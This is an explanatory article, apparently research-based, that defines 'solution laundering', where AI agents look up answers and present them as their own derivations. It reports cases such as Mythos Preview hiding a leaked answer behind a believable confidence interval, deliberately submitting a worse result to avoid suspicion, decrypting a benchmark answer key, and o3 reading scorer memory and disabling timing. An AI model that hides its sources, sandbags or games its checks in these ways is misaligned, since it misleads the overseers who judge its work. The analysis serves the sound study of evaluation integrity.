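# Solution laundering: AI agents that look up an answer and present it as their own derivation

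## An answer found and presented as worked out

Solution laundering is a failure in which an AI agent that was supposed to solve a problem itself gets the solution from somewhere else, such as a web page, a file or text memorised in training, and presents a derivation that hides this. The answer and every line of the derivation may be correct, but the derivation falsely implies that the agent used it to reach the answer. Pupils do the same when they copy a result from the back of the textbook and fill in the working above it.

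Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a case close to this in unusual detail. The report covers the abilities and safety of a language model that the company chose not to make generally available.

### The Mythos Preview episode

In an internal session, an early version of the model was asked to estimate a quantity whose true value was in database records it had been instructed not to read. While debugging an unrelated problem, the model wrote a search query that was too broad, and the results included the answer. It submitted that number as its estimate without disclosing where it came from, and added a confidence interval, a range showing how far off the estimate might be. The model had the exact figure, so it had no such uncertainty to report, but it widened the interval so that, according to its written reasoning, the range would look "tight but not implausibly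 tight".

That interval hides the lookup more than silence about the query does. Silence alone would only have omitted a fact, whereas a range of believable width is the kind of evidence that real estimation produces.

Anthropic gives two slightly different accounts of what seems to be the same episode. In the short summary, the model accidentally obtains the exact answer by a prohibited method and then tries to solve the question independently, reasoning along the way that its final answer must not be too accurate. In the detailed account, it submits the leaked value and adjusts only the interval. Both can be true if the model made some estimates of its own and then submitted the leaked figure anyway, but Anthropic does not say whether this happened. The difference matters somewhat because an agent that re-solves a problem after seeing the answer has done some real work, though it would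 be hard to tell afterwards how much the known answer influenced it. In both accounts, the model kept quiet about the leak and shaped its submission to avoid suspicion.

Researchers at Anthropic also examined the model's internal state during the episode. A language model computes with long lists of numbers called activations, and the researchers used two tools to interpret them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into many separate "features", each of which tends to become active around a particular concept, such as a security risk. An activation verbalizer is a language model that takes a single activation and describes it in plain English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) explain how to train one in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A partner model has to rebuild the original activation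 from the description alone. According to Anthropic's summary, *Natural language autoencoders*, the score depends on how close the rebuilt activation comes to the original, so a description that misses what the activation contained scores poorly.

When the model wrote the broad query, no concerning features were active, which suggests that the leak was accidental. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for possessing privileged information became strongly active, and a "point of no return" feature fired where the model observed that it now had the data. At this stage the verbalizer produced "I cannot undo seeing this information". Features for rationalising theft were active when the model reasoned that it had not meant to see the answer. While it composed the interval, features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active, and the verbalizer produced "I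 need to avoid looking like I knew the ground truth".

The sequence is persuasive because the same tools showed nothing alarming before the leak and a good deal after it. The wording of any single readout deserves less trust. Anthropic warns that the verbalizer can invent details, and gives weight to a concept mainly when it recurs. An active cheating feature is decent evidence that the model represented the situation as cheating, but much weaker evidence about what drove the behaviour. In experiments on other episodes, when researchers artificially strengthened features linked to transgressive actions, the model often became less likely to take the action and sometimes refused outright. The best evidence for the purpose of the interval is still the model's reasoning text, where that purpose is explicit.

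Anthropic has found such episodes to be very rare. In its internal testing, earlier versions of the model took apparently forbidden actions and then tried to conceal them in under 0.001% of interactions. Its automated monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its coding tool, and no clear case from the final version of the model. Anthropic says the rate may be higher in settings where a cover-up is a more obvious option.

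The same document reports a result that seems at odds with that clean record. In a test of AI research skills, the final version had to train a model on supplied data and predict the values in a test set. It used administrator access to find the true test values and the scoring code, then used these to train unfairly accurate models. It compared several candidates by mean squared error, which measures how far predictions fall from the true values. Three of them had errors of practically zero, 0.89 and 3.71. It submitted the one with 0.89 because it reasoned that an error near zero might look like cheating to a human reviewer.

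Anthropic classes this as possible sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). It also notes that a comment in the scoring code described this exploit as an interesting capability to observe, and that the model cited the comment as a possible justification. The transcript was one of only twenty that a researcher reviewed by hand after an automated screen of 1,000, and in four of the others the model found a way to cheat but did not use it. Still, the final version searched for the answers in this case, whereas the earlier version had found them by accident. Both versions made a perfect result worse so that it would look earned.

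Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, a journalist's account of the same episode, relays Anthropic's view that the model was trying to complete the user's task by unwanted means and had no unrelated hidden goal. That is a more ordinary failure, and developers should expect to see it again. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for the successor models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 says that the new model still sometimes takes reckless actions in service of a user's goal, and that internal analysis indicates the model is aware that these actions are transgressive. The shortcomings it lists include an attempt by the model to avoid a second review by claiming that its code came from a human.

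### Agents, reasoning text and rewards

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program lets it act in steps, using tools. The model writes a request to run a search, open a file or execute code, and the program carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model is working from. This cycle repeats until the model submits something. Mythos Preview could query a database only because of tool use, which is also how an answer gets in from outside. Once a result is in the working text, everything the model writes afterwards may depend on it.

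Current models write out their reasoning before answering, and often between steps, in text called a chain of thought. Developers read it to find out what a model is doing, and the remark about the interval shows why this is useful. But a model generates this text the same way it generates any other text, and it isn't a record of the underlying computation. Anthropic found a small number of training episodes in which internal evidence suggested the model was reasoning about how a grader would score the work, though its written reasoning didn't mention this.

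Training can widen that gap. If the score depends on the reasoning text, training favours reasoning that looks good to the grader, regardless of what else is going on. A technical error exposed about 8% of Mythos Preview's chains of thought to the reward function, as the AI safety organisation Redwood Research discusses in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The candid remark about the interval is no less credible as a result, because such pressure is unlikely to produce a confession, but innocent-looking reasoning in other transcripts becomes less reassuring.

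The derivation is the set of steps that the agent submits as leading from the problem to the answer, and the reader will usually see nothing more. It may follow the agent's chain of thought closely or have little to do with it.

These scores come from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model attempts tasks many times and a grader scores each attempt. An algorithm then adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, so a successful shortcut scores the same as honest work. Outcome rewards are easy to compute when a program can check the answer. During the training of Mythos Preview, the model occasionally got around network restrictions to download data that let it shortcut the assigned task. Anthropic saw attempts in about 0.05% of training episodes and successes in about 0.01%.

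A process reward depends instead on how the grader rates the written steps. It catches an agent that gives a correct answer with nonsensical working, but it doesn't assess whether the agent used the written steps to reach its answer.

For many tasks, it doesn't matter whether an agent looks up the answer or works it out. A person who wants to know why a program crashes is glad if the agent looks it up. People ask for an agent's own work when they want something besides the answer, such as to learn what the agent can do on problems that have no answer to look up, or to know whom to credit for an idea. A dispute over credit became public in August 2026, when the mathematician Steven Miller objected in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that an argument he and a collaborator had published in 2016 was passed off as new in an AI-generated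 proof about packing balls in high-dimensional space. The resemblance alone does not show whether the model took the argument from the literature or arrived at it independently.

### Factoring 8051

The difficulty is easier to see in a small problem, such as writing 8051 as a product of two smaller whole numbers and showing the working.

The number 8051 comes from a school mathematics contest held around 1960. In *A Tale of Two Sieves*, Pomerance (1996) recalls having five minutes to factor it without a pocket calculator. Trial division, which means trying one possible divisor after another up to the square root of 8051 (about 90), would have worked, and he was confident of finishing in time. But he thought the person who set the problem must have had a cleverer method in mind. He spent a couple of minutes looking for it and went back to dividing too late to solve the problem.

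The clever way starts from the fact that 8051 lies just below a perfect square. An honest solver takes the next square above it and subtracts:

90² = 8100

8100 − 8051 = 49 = 7²

So 8051 = 90² − 7². A difference of two squares always splits into a product, because a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b), and therefore

8051 = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97.

This is Fermat's factoring method. If 8100 had not worked, the solver would have tried 91², 92² and so on until the difference was a square. The first attempt works here because 83 and 97 are both close to the square root of 8051. Only a small fraction of numbers have a divisor so close to their square root, and Pomerance points out that in the worst cases the method is far slower than trial division. Trying it on 8051 therefore takes some judgement about the problem, or some luck. Either way, the solver starts with 8051 and does not have the factors until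 the last line.

Suppose a second agent has the same task and a search tool. It searches for the number and finds a page that gives "83 × 97", but it still has to show some working. Half the sum of 83 and 97 is 90, and half their difference is 7, which are the two numbers the working needs. Pomerance gives the identity behind this, ab = (½(a + b))² − (½(a − b))², which turns any pair of known factors into a difference of squares. The second agent can then write, possibly word for word as the honest solver did, that the next square above 8051 is 8100, that the difference is 49, that 49 is 7², and that the factors are therefore 83 and 97.

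An outcome reward gives both submissions the same score because 83 times 97 is 8051. A process reward does too, because every step is true and follows from the one before. The Mythos Preview episode left behind a stray query and some candid reasoning, but here the agent that worked out the factors and the agent that looked them up submit identical text. Any difference between the two must therefore lie outside what they submitted.

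## What makes a case solution laundering

The two agents that factored 8051 submitted the same text, so a definition of solution laundering can't rest on the submission alone. It also has to cover what the task asked for, how the agent got to the answer, and what the submission leads a judge to believe (the judge being whoever assesses the work, whether a person, a program or another model). A case counts as laundering when four conditions hold together:

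1. The task calls for the agent's own reasoning.
2. The answer, or the step that decides it, came from a source.
3. The submitted derivation is not how the agent reached the answer.
4. The submission omits or denies the source, and so misleads the judge.

Dropping any of these conditions would make the definition too broad. Without the first, it would cover an agent that looks up why a program crashes and then explains the fault, though nobody wanted the agent to rediscover the cause. Without the second, it would cover an agent that stumbles on the answer by its own trial and error and then writes up a tidier route, as many honest authors do. The third excludes agents that only stay silent about their source. An agent that looks up "83 × 97" and submits only that has hidden the lookup, but it hasn't given a false account of how it found the factors. Without the fourth, the definition would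 cover an agent that writes "these factors came from a web page, and here is a proof that they are right". That agent may have failed the exercise, but it hasn't misled anyone.

The Mythos Preview episode clearly meets the first, second and fourth conditions. It meets the third in a weaker form, because Anthropic describes a confidence interval that falsely suggested real estimation, not a chain of steps.

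The answer doesn't have to be correct. An agent that copies a wrong answer and builds working to fit it is laundering too.

### The order of events

In an agent's own work, the derivation produces the answer. In laundering, the answer comes first:

Own work: problem → derivation → answer

Laundering: source → answer → derivation

The honest solver factored 8051 by first finding 90 and 7. The second agent already had the factors and used them to work out 90 and 7. Readers see the honest solver's order in both cases, because a written derivation always runs from problem to answer.

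Interfering with something can test whether it is a cause, which suggests two checks. An investigator can remove the source and see whether the answer changes, or break the derivation and see whether the answer stays the same. If somebody changed the 49 in the working to 48, an agent that depended on the working would get stuck, since 48 isn't a square, but one that already had the factors could still write 83 × 97.

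Removing the source takes care, because deleting a page can change the rest of a search, and an extra page can change an agent's behaviour even if the answer on it is wrong. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, therefore ran each question in three versions. The first gave the agent only the information that the test allowed, the second added a source containing the correct answer, and the third added the same source with a wrong answer of the same type and similar length. On 135 questions, three open models scored 19.1 to 25.9 percentage points higher with the correct answer than with the wrong one, so their success depended on which answer the source contained. An accusation of laundering is usually about a single run, but Luo and Peng say that these averages don't establish what caused the answer in any single run.

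The check can also miss copying. An agent that could have factored 8051 unaided will still give the right answer when the page is gone, even if it copied the answer when the page was there. A changed answer is therefore evidence that the agent relied on the source, but getting the same answer doesn't rule out copying.

Corrupting a step of the derivation to test whether the answer depends on it has a similar weakness. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took problems that small open models had solved correctly, altered one step of the chain of thought, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The model could ignore the error, notice and correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer. One model, Gemma-2-9B, followed the error in only 3.9% of trials on school mathematics problems, against 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. It had not taken the school answers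 from a web page or file, but could do the sums without relying on its written steps.

An answer that survives a broken derivation didn't depend on the broken step, but the agent may still have worked it out itself. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) argues that testing an answer by breaking its derivation means little unless the model does clearly worse on the question without a chain of thought. Garcia also found that models often just read off a closing line such as "The answer is 24". Deleting that line made a small model about 19 times less sensitive to errors in the last third of the chain, so a test that leaves it in may be measuring where the answer is written. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that larger models' answers are often robust too, with the removal of any single step changing answers to medical questions less than 2% of the time.

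The two checks are more useful together. If an agent stops giving the answer when the source is removed, but still gives it when the derivation is broken, its behavior fits the causal form of laundering much better than it fits honest work.

### Having a reason and using it

Laundering fakes a link that philosophers call the basing relation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, this relation holds between a reason and a belief when the reason is one for which the person holds the belief. Somebody can have an excellent reason for a belief but hold it because of something else. Korcz (1997), in *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*, describes such a belief as merely justifiable rather than justified.

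The encyclopedia's best-known example comes from the philosopher Keith Lehrer. A superstitious lawyer becomes convinced by a card reading that a client, guilty of seven murders, is innocent of an eighth. The lawyer then finds a complicated but sound argument for the same conclusion. The murders are so grisly that the argument alone could never overcome the lawyer's wish to blame one culprit for all eight, so only faith in the cards sustains the belief. Lehrer thought the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman, another philosopher, thought it wrong to credit the lawyer with knowledge if the cards alone fixed the belief. A court that heard only the argument would not know about the cards, just as the reader of a laundered derivation does not know that the answer was looked up.

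Some theories of basing closely resemble the two checks. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) summarises the dispositional account, on which a belief rests on a reason if the person would tend to revise or drop the belief on losing the reason. It also covers Kevin McCain's theory, on which the test is whether intervening on the reason would change the belief once other redundant causes are set aside. That qualification deals with the agent that could have factored 8051 anyway. Bondy compares such cases to a table with four corner legs and one in the centre, which would stay up without the corner legs even though they help to hold it up.

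*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies the idea to language models and concludes that their outputs systematically lack proper basing. That seems too strong as a general claim, because when Gemma followed an altered step to a wrong answer, its written reasoning affected the result.

The parallel with laundering is also limited, because basing is about what supports a belief now, while laundering is about how the agent first got the answer. An agent that looks up 83 × 97 and then multiplies the numbers has a good reason to believe the result. On a theory by the philosopher Ru Ye, also in the encyclopedia, a person can acquire a belief first and base it on a good reason later. A launderer may therefore end up with a well-founded belief, but its implied claim of origination, that it produced the solution by its own reasoning, is still false.

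### Hard cases

A lookup isn't laundering if the agent discloses it, however little work the agent did. But the disclosure has to reach the judge and cover what the source supplied. If an agent copied the factors, saying "I consulted some references" would not be enough.

A lookup made only to check a finished result isn't laundering either, because the derivation had already produced the answer. But if the source disagrees and the agent adopts the source's answer, adjusts its working to match and doesn't mention the correction, the case meets all four conditions. An agent that instead finds and corrects the mistake in its own working has taken less from the source, but the judge still needs to know that the lookup revealed the mistake.

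Borrowing a single step matters if that step is what makes the problem hard. When factoring 8051, an agent that looked up 90² = 8100 would skip only a moment's arithmetic, but a hint that 8051 is a difference of two squares would give it the idea Pomerance spent his time searching for, and the rest is routine. An agent that used the hint and hid it would be laundering even if it did all the remaining arithmetic itself. Judges will sometimes disagree about which step is decisive, and the definition can't settle that unless we know what the task was meant to test.

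A case is harder to judge when the agent sees the answer by accident and then solves the problem itself. If its own working produced the submitted answer, the third condition fails and the case isn't laundering. It helps to ask what the agent would have submitted if that working had given a different result. If it would have kept reworking the problem until it got 83 × 97, the submitted answer came from the source. Even an agent that tries to ignore the answer may benefit from it, since knowing that the factors are close together makes Fermat's method an obvious choice. The agent should disclose what it saw, because neither it nor the judge can easily tell how much the answer helped.

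Finally, the lookup may no longer be in the agent's context, the text it is working from. The context has a maximum length, so on long tasks many systems use compaction, which replaces older material with a summary. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) warns that these summaries erase the provenance an agent would need to revisit its own reasoning. *KVMem* (2026) states formally that, because compaction loses information, two different histories H₁ and H₂ can have the same summary, C(H₁) = C(H₂). For example, the agent might have calculated the factors of 8051 in one history and found them on a page in the other, but both summaries might contain only "factors: 83 and 97".

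There is evidence that agents lose track of such differences. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, found that after compaction an agent can't tell whether a statement in its summary came from its environment or was inferred by the summarising model. In 29 of the 35 failed runs they analysed, the fatal action carried out a specific entry in the summary, and nothing the environment had returned supported 22 of those entries. Their agents mistook inferences for facts. In laundering, the agent would make the opposite mistake and take something it had looked up for its own result, but the information would likewise lack a label showing where it came from.

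People make this mistake too. *Plagiarism and unethical practices in literature* reports experiments by Stark and colleagues (2007) in which people who had improved on someone else's idea became more likely to remember it as their own.

If the agent with the uninformative summary now writes out Fermat's method as its working, its submission meets all four conditions. Whether to call this laundering depends on whether the word requires an intent to deceive.

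### Whether laundering requires intent

Philosophers usually require intent for deception. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), the two key elements of deception are causing a false belief in someone else and having an intention or goal in doing so, which excludes people who mislead by accident. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, applies a similar standard to language models and illustrates it with a machine that flips two coins. One coin determines whether it trades on inside information, and the other determines whether it admits to this. The machine trades without admitting it a quarter of the time, but nothing in it chose the concealment for its effect on anyone.

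Shkolnikov also warns against relying on a model's later account of its reasons. A model told to pick a secret number and reply only "DONE" may later say it picked 7, though it may not have chosen a number until it was asked for one. An agent asked why it left out a source could make up a motive in the same way.

The opposing view compares what an agent reported with what it did. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) counts a report as deceptive if it materially misleads the user about the task, the agent's actions or the outcome, whatever the agent intended. It counts an omission as concealment only if the agent already knew the omitted fact, and it treats the result of running code as known only from the next turn. *AI Deception* (2025) also defines deception by its effects, so that researchers can detect it without assuming that models have mental states, but accepts that intent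 matters when a model's reasoning suggests strategic manipulation. This view has a precedent in academic rules, since *A model of the interrelationship between research ethics and research integrity* recognises both intentional and unintentional plagiarism.

For solution laundering, the second view works better. Someone with the task, the submission and a good record of the agent's actions can establish the four conditions, but may not be able to establish intent. The harm to the judge is also the same, because anyone who reads the derivation of 8051 will overestimate what the agent can do, whether the agent hid the page or lost track of it. The agent with the uninformative summary has therefore submitted a laundered solution, though calling it a liar would be unfair. The definition treats an answer the same way if the agent unknowingly recalled it from training.

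Intent still affects what a developer should do. An agent that lost track of a source needs better records, but one that hides sources on purpose may hide other things too. Shkolnikov suggests checking whether a model favours a falsehood more when it gains something by it. In the trading example, denying a trade that happened protects the profit, while admitting to a trade that never happened gains nothing. The equivalent test for solution laundering would compare how often an agent leaves out its sources on tasks that demand its own work and on tasks where lookups are welcome. A much higher rate on the first kind would suggest concealment, and similar rates would suggest carelessness.

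### Solution hacking

The most closely related concept, the solution hack, has a confusingly similar name. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a solution that has the correct answer but, at an essential step, uses a shortcut in place of the reasoning the problem was meant to test. Typical shortcuts are numerical search, enumeration, guessing, and recalling a likely answer and then checking that it fits. In one problem, a model had to find the six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied groups of primes until one product matched. It got full credit without doing any of the number theory the problem was designed to test.

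Ren and colleagues use three questions to decide whether a solution is a hack:

- **T1, targeted crux:** does the shortcut replace an essential step that the problem is meant to test? Guessing a minor intermediate value doesn't count.
- **T2, capability bypass:** does the method avoid the ability being tested, or is it another legitimate way of using it? Differing from the reference solution is fine.
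- **T3, derivational support:** does the reasoning establish the answer independently, or only show that a candidate fits some of the conditions?

Testing candidates can be legitimate in one solution and solution laundering in another. Two models did this in a pair of chemistry answers. The first derived an equation from the data, then tried iron and used the equation to rule out alternatives. The second recalled thallium sulfate and checked that it had the required 81% metal by mass, but did not rule out thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%) by calculating their percentages.

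To measure how common this is, Ren and colleagues had experts with PhDs label 300 solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The experts found hacks in 35.2% of them. The researchers used these labels to calibrate an automatic judge built from three language models, then applied it to many more solutions. It flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% at competition level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard expert questions. On the two harder levels, some of the answers marked correct were also hacks. GPT-4.1, an older and weaker model, had the highest share, at 44.1%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest, at 8.2%.

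The judge found only 61% of the hacks that the experts had confirmed, and Ren and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds. The support for that is weaker than the 61% suggests, because the judge also made false alarms. On the labelled solutions, it missed 40 hacks and flagged 32 clean solutions. In a set with fewer real hacks, false alarms could outnumber misses, which would make the measured rate too high. The low rate on easy problems shows that false alarms are rare there, though.

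A second experiment supports the claim that shortcuts inflated many of these scores. Under the strictest of several prompts, which banned shortcuts and let models say that they couldn't solve a problem rigorously, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of answers that were both correct and free of hacks fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%, so most of the lost accuracy had come from shortcuts. Ren and colleagues included the option to give up because a model without it might hide its shortcuts, which would be closer to laundering.

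The main difference is that a solution hack lacks a valid derivation, while laundering usually supplies one. A reader with enough expertise can therefore detect a hack from the text. The automatic judge is given only the problem and the solution, which is often enough to detect a hack. But the laundered factoring of 8051 would pass all three questions, because the solution includes the crucial step and the algebra proves the answer.

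One physics case is borderline. A model asked to derive the shape of a hanging elastic rope got stuck, remembered that the answer was a parabola ("I've seen this") and added a two-line justification. If it had used the remembered answer to construct a full derivation and removed the remark, the judge would have had no evidence that the model had recalled the answer.

Solution laundering also differs from hacking in that disclosure ends it. Under Ren and colleagues' rules, admitting to a hack doesn't excuse it, because the model has still skipped the required work.

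### Other neighbours

Laundering misleads the judge about the agent, so it differs from plagiarism, which wrongs the earlier author by withholding credit. One act can be both, but an agent that copies from its examiner's answer key may not deprive anyone of credit they wanted. Reward hacking is broader and means scoring well on a reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Laundering is reward hacking when the reward was meant to measure reasoning, but an agent can also launder in ordinary use, where nobody is scoring it.

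Agents also report work that never happened. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave agents broken tools and missing files and found that many guessed the results or fabricated the files without saying so. They call this agentic upward deception and define it as Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g), where g is the user's goal, R is the agent's final report, τ is the record of what it did, and Φ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The inequality holds when the report indicates success but the record shows failure. Laundering meets this definition if the goal is for the agent to factor 8051 by its own reasoning, but not if the goal is just to factor 8051, since an agent that looks up the factors still delivers them.

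Two other failures are also called "laundering". *Data Laundering* (Mansurov, Sakip and Aji, 2025) uses the word for passing knowledge of a benchmark into a model through distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. This hidden transfer happens in training, and researchers can cause it unintentionally. *Dead Cognitions* (Tuor and Claude, 2026) uses "attribution laundering" for cases where a chatbot does the thinking and credits the user with the insight, so the false credit goes to the user instead of the model.

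| Failure | What people get wrong | Does it show in the text? | Does disclosure end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution laundering | How the agent reached the answer | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Solution hacking | Whether the required reasoning took place | Yes, to an expert | No |
| Plagiarism | Whose idea or wording it is | Yes, to someone who knows the original | Yes |
| Agentic upward deception | Whether the agent did the task | Often only in the record | Yes |
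| Data laundering | What a benchmark score measures | No | Partly, as the score stays inflated |
| Attribution laundering | How much the user contributed | Yes, in the conversation | Yes |

Two further terms overlap with parts of the definition. Search-time contamination happens when a search during a test returns the question or its answer, whether or not the agent then hides that source. Unfaithful reasoning leaves out or misstates what determined an answer, and can happen without any outside source.

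## How agents come by answers they did not work out

An agent can get an answer from a web search, the files and tools it works with, or its own memory. Researchers have measured all three, but they mostly checked whether the answer reached the agent, not what the agent then claimed about its work. Their figures show how often an answer comes from a source, which is only one of the four conditions for laundering.

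### Web search

Developers often test agents on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers. Many benchmarks are public, so an agent that searches the web during a test may find the test itself. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this is among agents that search, read pages and search again until they have enough for an answer. The researchers did most of their work with Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent whose queries, pages and reasoning they could inspect. It answered 6,803 questions from six medical benchmarks.

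Wang and colleagues distinguish three levels of leakage, each with its own detection method:

- Benchmark metadata leakage: the search results include a web address that points to a benchmark or to a site that hosts exam questions. A program compares each address with a list of patterns, such as dataset names and flashcard sites.
- Question-context leakage: a page that the agent opens contains the wording of the question but not the answer. A program finds the longest stretch of text that the page shares with the question and divides its length by the length of the question.
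- Explicit answer leakage: the page contains both the question and its answer. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reads the page and flags it only if long passages match word for word and the correct answer appears with them.

Under the strict rule, a clinical guideline from which the agent could deduce the answer, for example, does not count as explicit leakage. The agent's job legitimately includes looking up medical facts, but not finding the solved exam question.

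Human reviewers checked the accuracy of the explicit-leakage detector on two of the benchmarks. On 160 questions from Medbullets, every leak it flagged was real, and it found 83% of the leaks the reviewers found. On MedQA, about 95% of the flagged leaks were real, but nobody counted the leaks it missed.

The detector found leaked answers to 618 questions, or about 9% of the total. Most of these questions came from MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance exam questions that exam-preparation sites and forums have copied widely.

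| Benchmark | Questions | Questions with a leaked answer | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy where the answer leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 (24%) | 87% | 95% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 42 (8%) | 95% | 98% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 (3%) | 76% | 89% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 (3%) | 91% | 97% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biology and chemistry | 149 | 3 (2%) | 25% | 100% |
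| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 (1%) | 41% | 74% |

In Wang and colleagues' tests, the agent did far better on MedXpertQA questions whose answers had leaked than on MedXpertQA as a whole, but it still got about a quarter of the leaked questions wrong. Their counts therefore don't quite support their claim that accuracy exceeded 95% once an answer had leaked, however hard the questions were.

The agent's behaviour during the search is better evidence that it used what it found. Wang and colleagues compared its working answer just before and just after each leak. The share of correct working answers rose from 8% to 90% on MedQA and from 19% to 79% on MedMCQA. Part of that rise comes from the scoring, which counts a step with no working answer as wrong. In one MedQA run, though, the agent was following its own reasoning until it opened a page containing the answer on Chegg, a homework-help site. It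 then abandoned that reasoning and adopted the leaked answer.

Some websites list the answer options in a different order from the benchmark, which could mislead the agent for a step or two before it corrected itself. The order of options on another page shouldn't affect an agent that is reasoning from the medical facts, so the agent appears to have been copying.

The effect on overall scores is less clear. Wang and colleagues report that scores were inflated by up to 4%, with the most inflation on questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That seems too high for leaked answers alone, because only three of those 149 questions had one, and leaving them out lowers the score only from 24.8% to 23.3%. The 4% matches the gap between the overall score and the 20.8% that the agent scored when no benchmark address turned up in its searches, but those questions may have been harder. On MedQA and MedMCQA,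 the agent did better when no such address turned up.

Agents also don't always need the answers they come across. For 60 of 100 MedQA questions, Gemini Deep Research, Google's commercial agent, visited a page with both the question and the answer, but it scored 99% with web search and 97% without. Another commercial agent, Valyu, came across no such pages for the same 100 questions, apparently because it searches curated sources such as the medical database PubMed. When Wang and colleagues switched to questions written from PubMed articles, Valyu came across most of the answers too.

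This evidence shows that agents retrieved answers, but it doesn't establish whether they presented those answers as their own derivations. The benchmarks score the final answer, and Wang and colleagues didn't examine whether the agents' explanations hid the pages they had used.

### The BrowseComp answer key

BrowseComp is unusual because searching the web is the task. Its 1,266 questions have answers that are hard to find online, and an agent is supposed to track them down from scattered clues.

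In March 2026, Anthropic corrected the BrowseComp scores it had published for its model Claude Opus 4.6. An improved cheating detector had flagged 11 answers that a team of agents running the model had taken from benchmark material. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, and the agents still got 8 of the 11 right. The team's score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For the model working as a single agent, Anthropic marked three more answers as wrong without rerunning the problems, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

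Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, did worse without the leaks. When Anthropic made the same correction for it, only 5 of 11 flagged problems stayed correct. Neither model's repeat successes show that it ignored the leaked answers the first time, since an agent that can work out an answer itself may still copy it.

In two of the 1,266 tasks, Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and obtained the answer key. According to The Decoder's news report *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*, the model came to suspect a test after hundreds of failed searches, because the question was so oddly specific that somebody might have written it for a benchmark. It then went through the benchmarks it knew of until it identified BrowseComp. It tried the same thing in 16 other tasks and failed. The Decoder gives the rate of such cases as 0.87%, but that is 11 out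 of 1,266, so it must cover all the flagged answers and not just these two.

Anthropic doesn't regard this as an alignment failure, because nobody had restricted the model's searches, but it thinks the episode raises concerns about how far a model might go to complete a task.

In one of the two successful runs, the model submitted the answer from the key directly. In the other, it first confirmed the answer with an ordinary web search. The second run is closer to laundering because the search produced evidence that the model could have presented as its route to the answer. Anthropic found that the model went to unusual lengths to retrieve the answer, but there is no report that it presented the search this way, and BrowseComp scores only the answer.

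### Files and tools

An agent can sometimes find an answer without leaving its working environment. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, once accidentally left the solution to a hacking challenge in a configuration file, and the agents it was testing found it. Similarly, in the Mythos Preview episode, the answer came from a database query.

In 2025, Hamin and Edelman described a search through CAISI's old test records for "solution contamination", their term for an agent getting information that improperly reveals the solution to a task. A language model screened the records, and people confirmed each successful case. The researchers treat the resulting rates as lower bounds.

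One of the tests was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges in which the agent must break into a system or analyse its software to find a secret string. The challenges come from past competitions, and contestants have published many of the solutions. CAISI found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 used an online solution to solve a challenge, and one case involving the older model o3. Such lookups accounted for 0.3% of the records.

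The other was SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair real bugs in open-source software. Programmers have since fixed these bugs, so newer versions of the software contain the solutions. CAISI had given the agents internet access to install the packages they needed. In two cases, about 0.1% of the records, o3 used that access to read a newer version of the code. CAISI also found that agents tried to solve tasks in unintended ways much more often than they succeeded in doing so.

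A more recent audit produced a far higher figure. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), the software company Cursor had a model review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, another software-repair benchmark. The reviewing model judged that in 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved a known solution instead of deriving one.

The two figures aren't directly comparable. Cursor's figure is a share of successes, while CAISI's is a share of all records. Cursor also tested a newer model and relied on another model's judgement, whereas people confirmed CAISI's cases. Still, the gap is so wide that the 2025 rates are probably a poor guide to current agents.

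Neither audit shows that agents laundered solutions. A repaired program doesn't include an account of how the agent arrived at the repair, so it contains no false derivation. CAISI's *Background* defines cheating by what the evaluator meant to measure, whether or not the model understood that it was breaking a rule, so CAISI wasn't looking for deception either.

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, describes agents getting hold of an existing implementation or answer that the test uses to check their work in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip, and the scoring system compared the program's output with a correct answer computed beforehand. o3's code found this answer in the scoring system's memory and returned it. The code also disabled a step needed to time the program properly, so the program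 appeared to run almost instantly.

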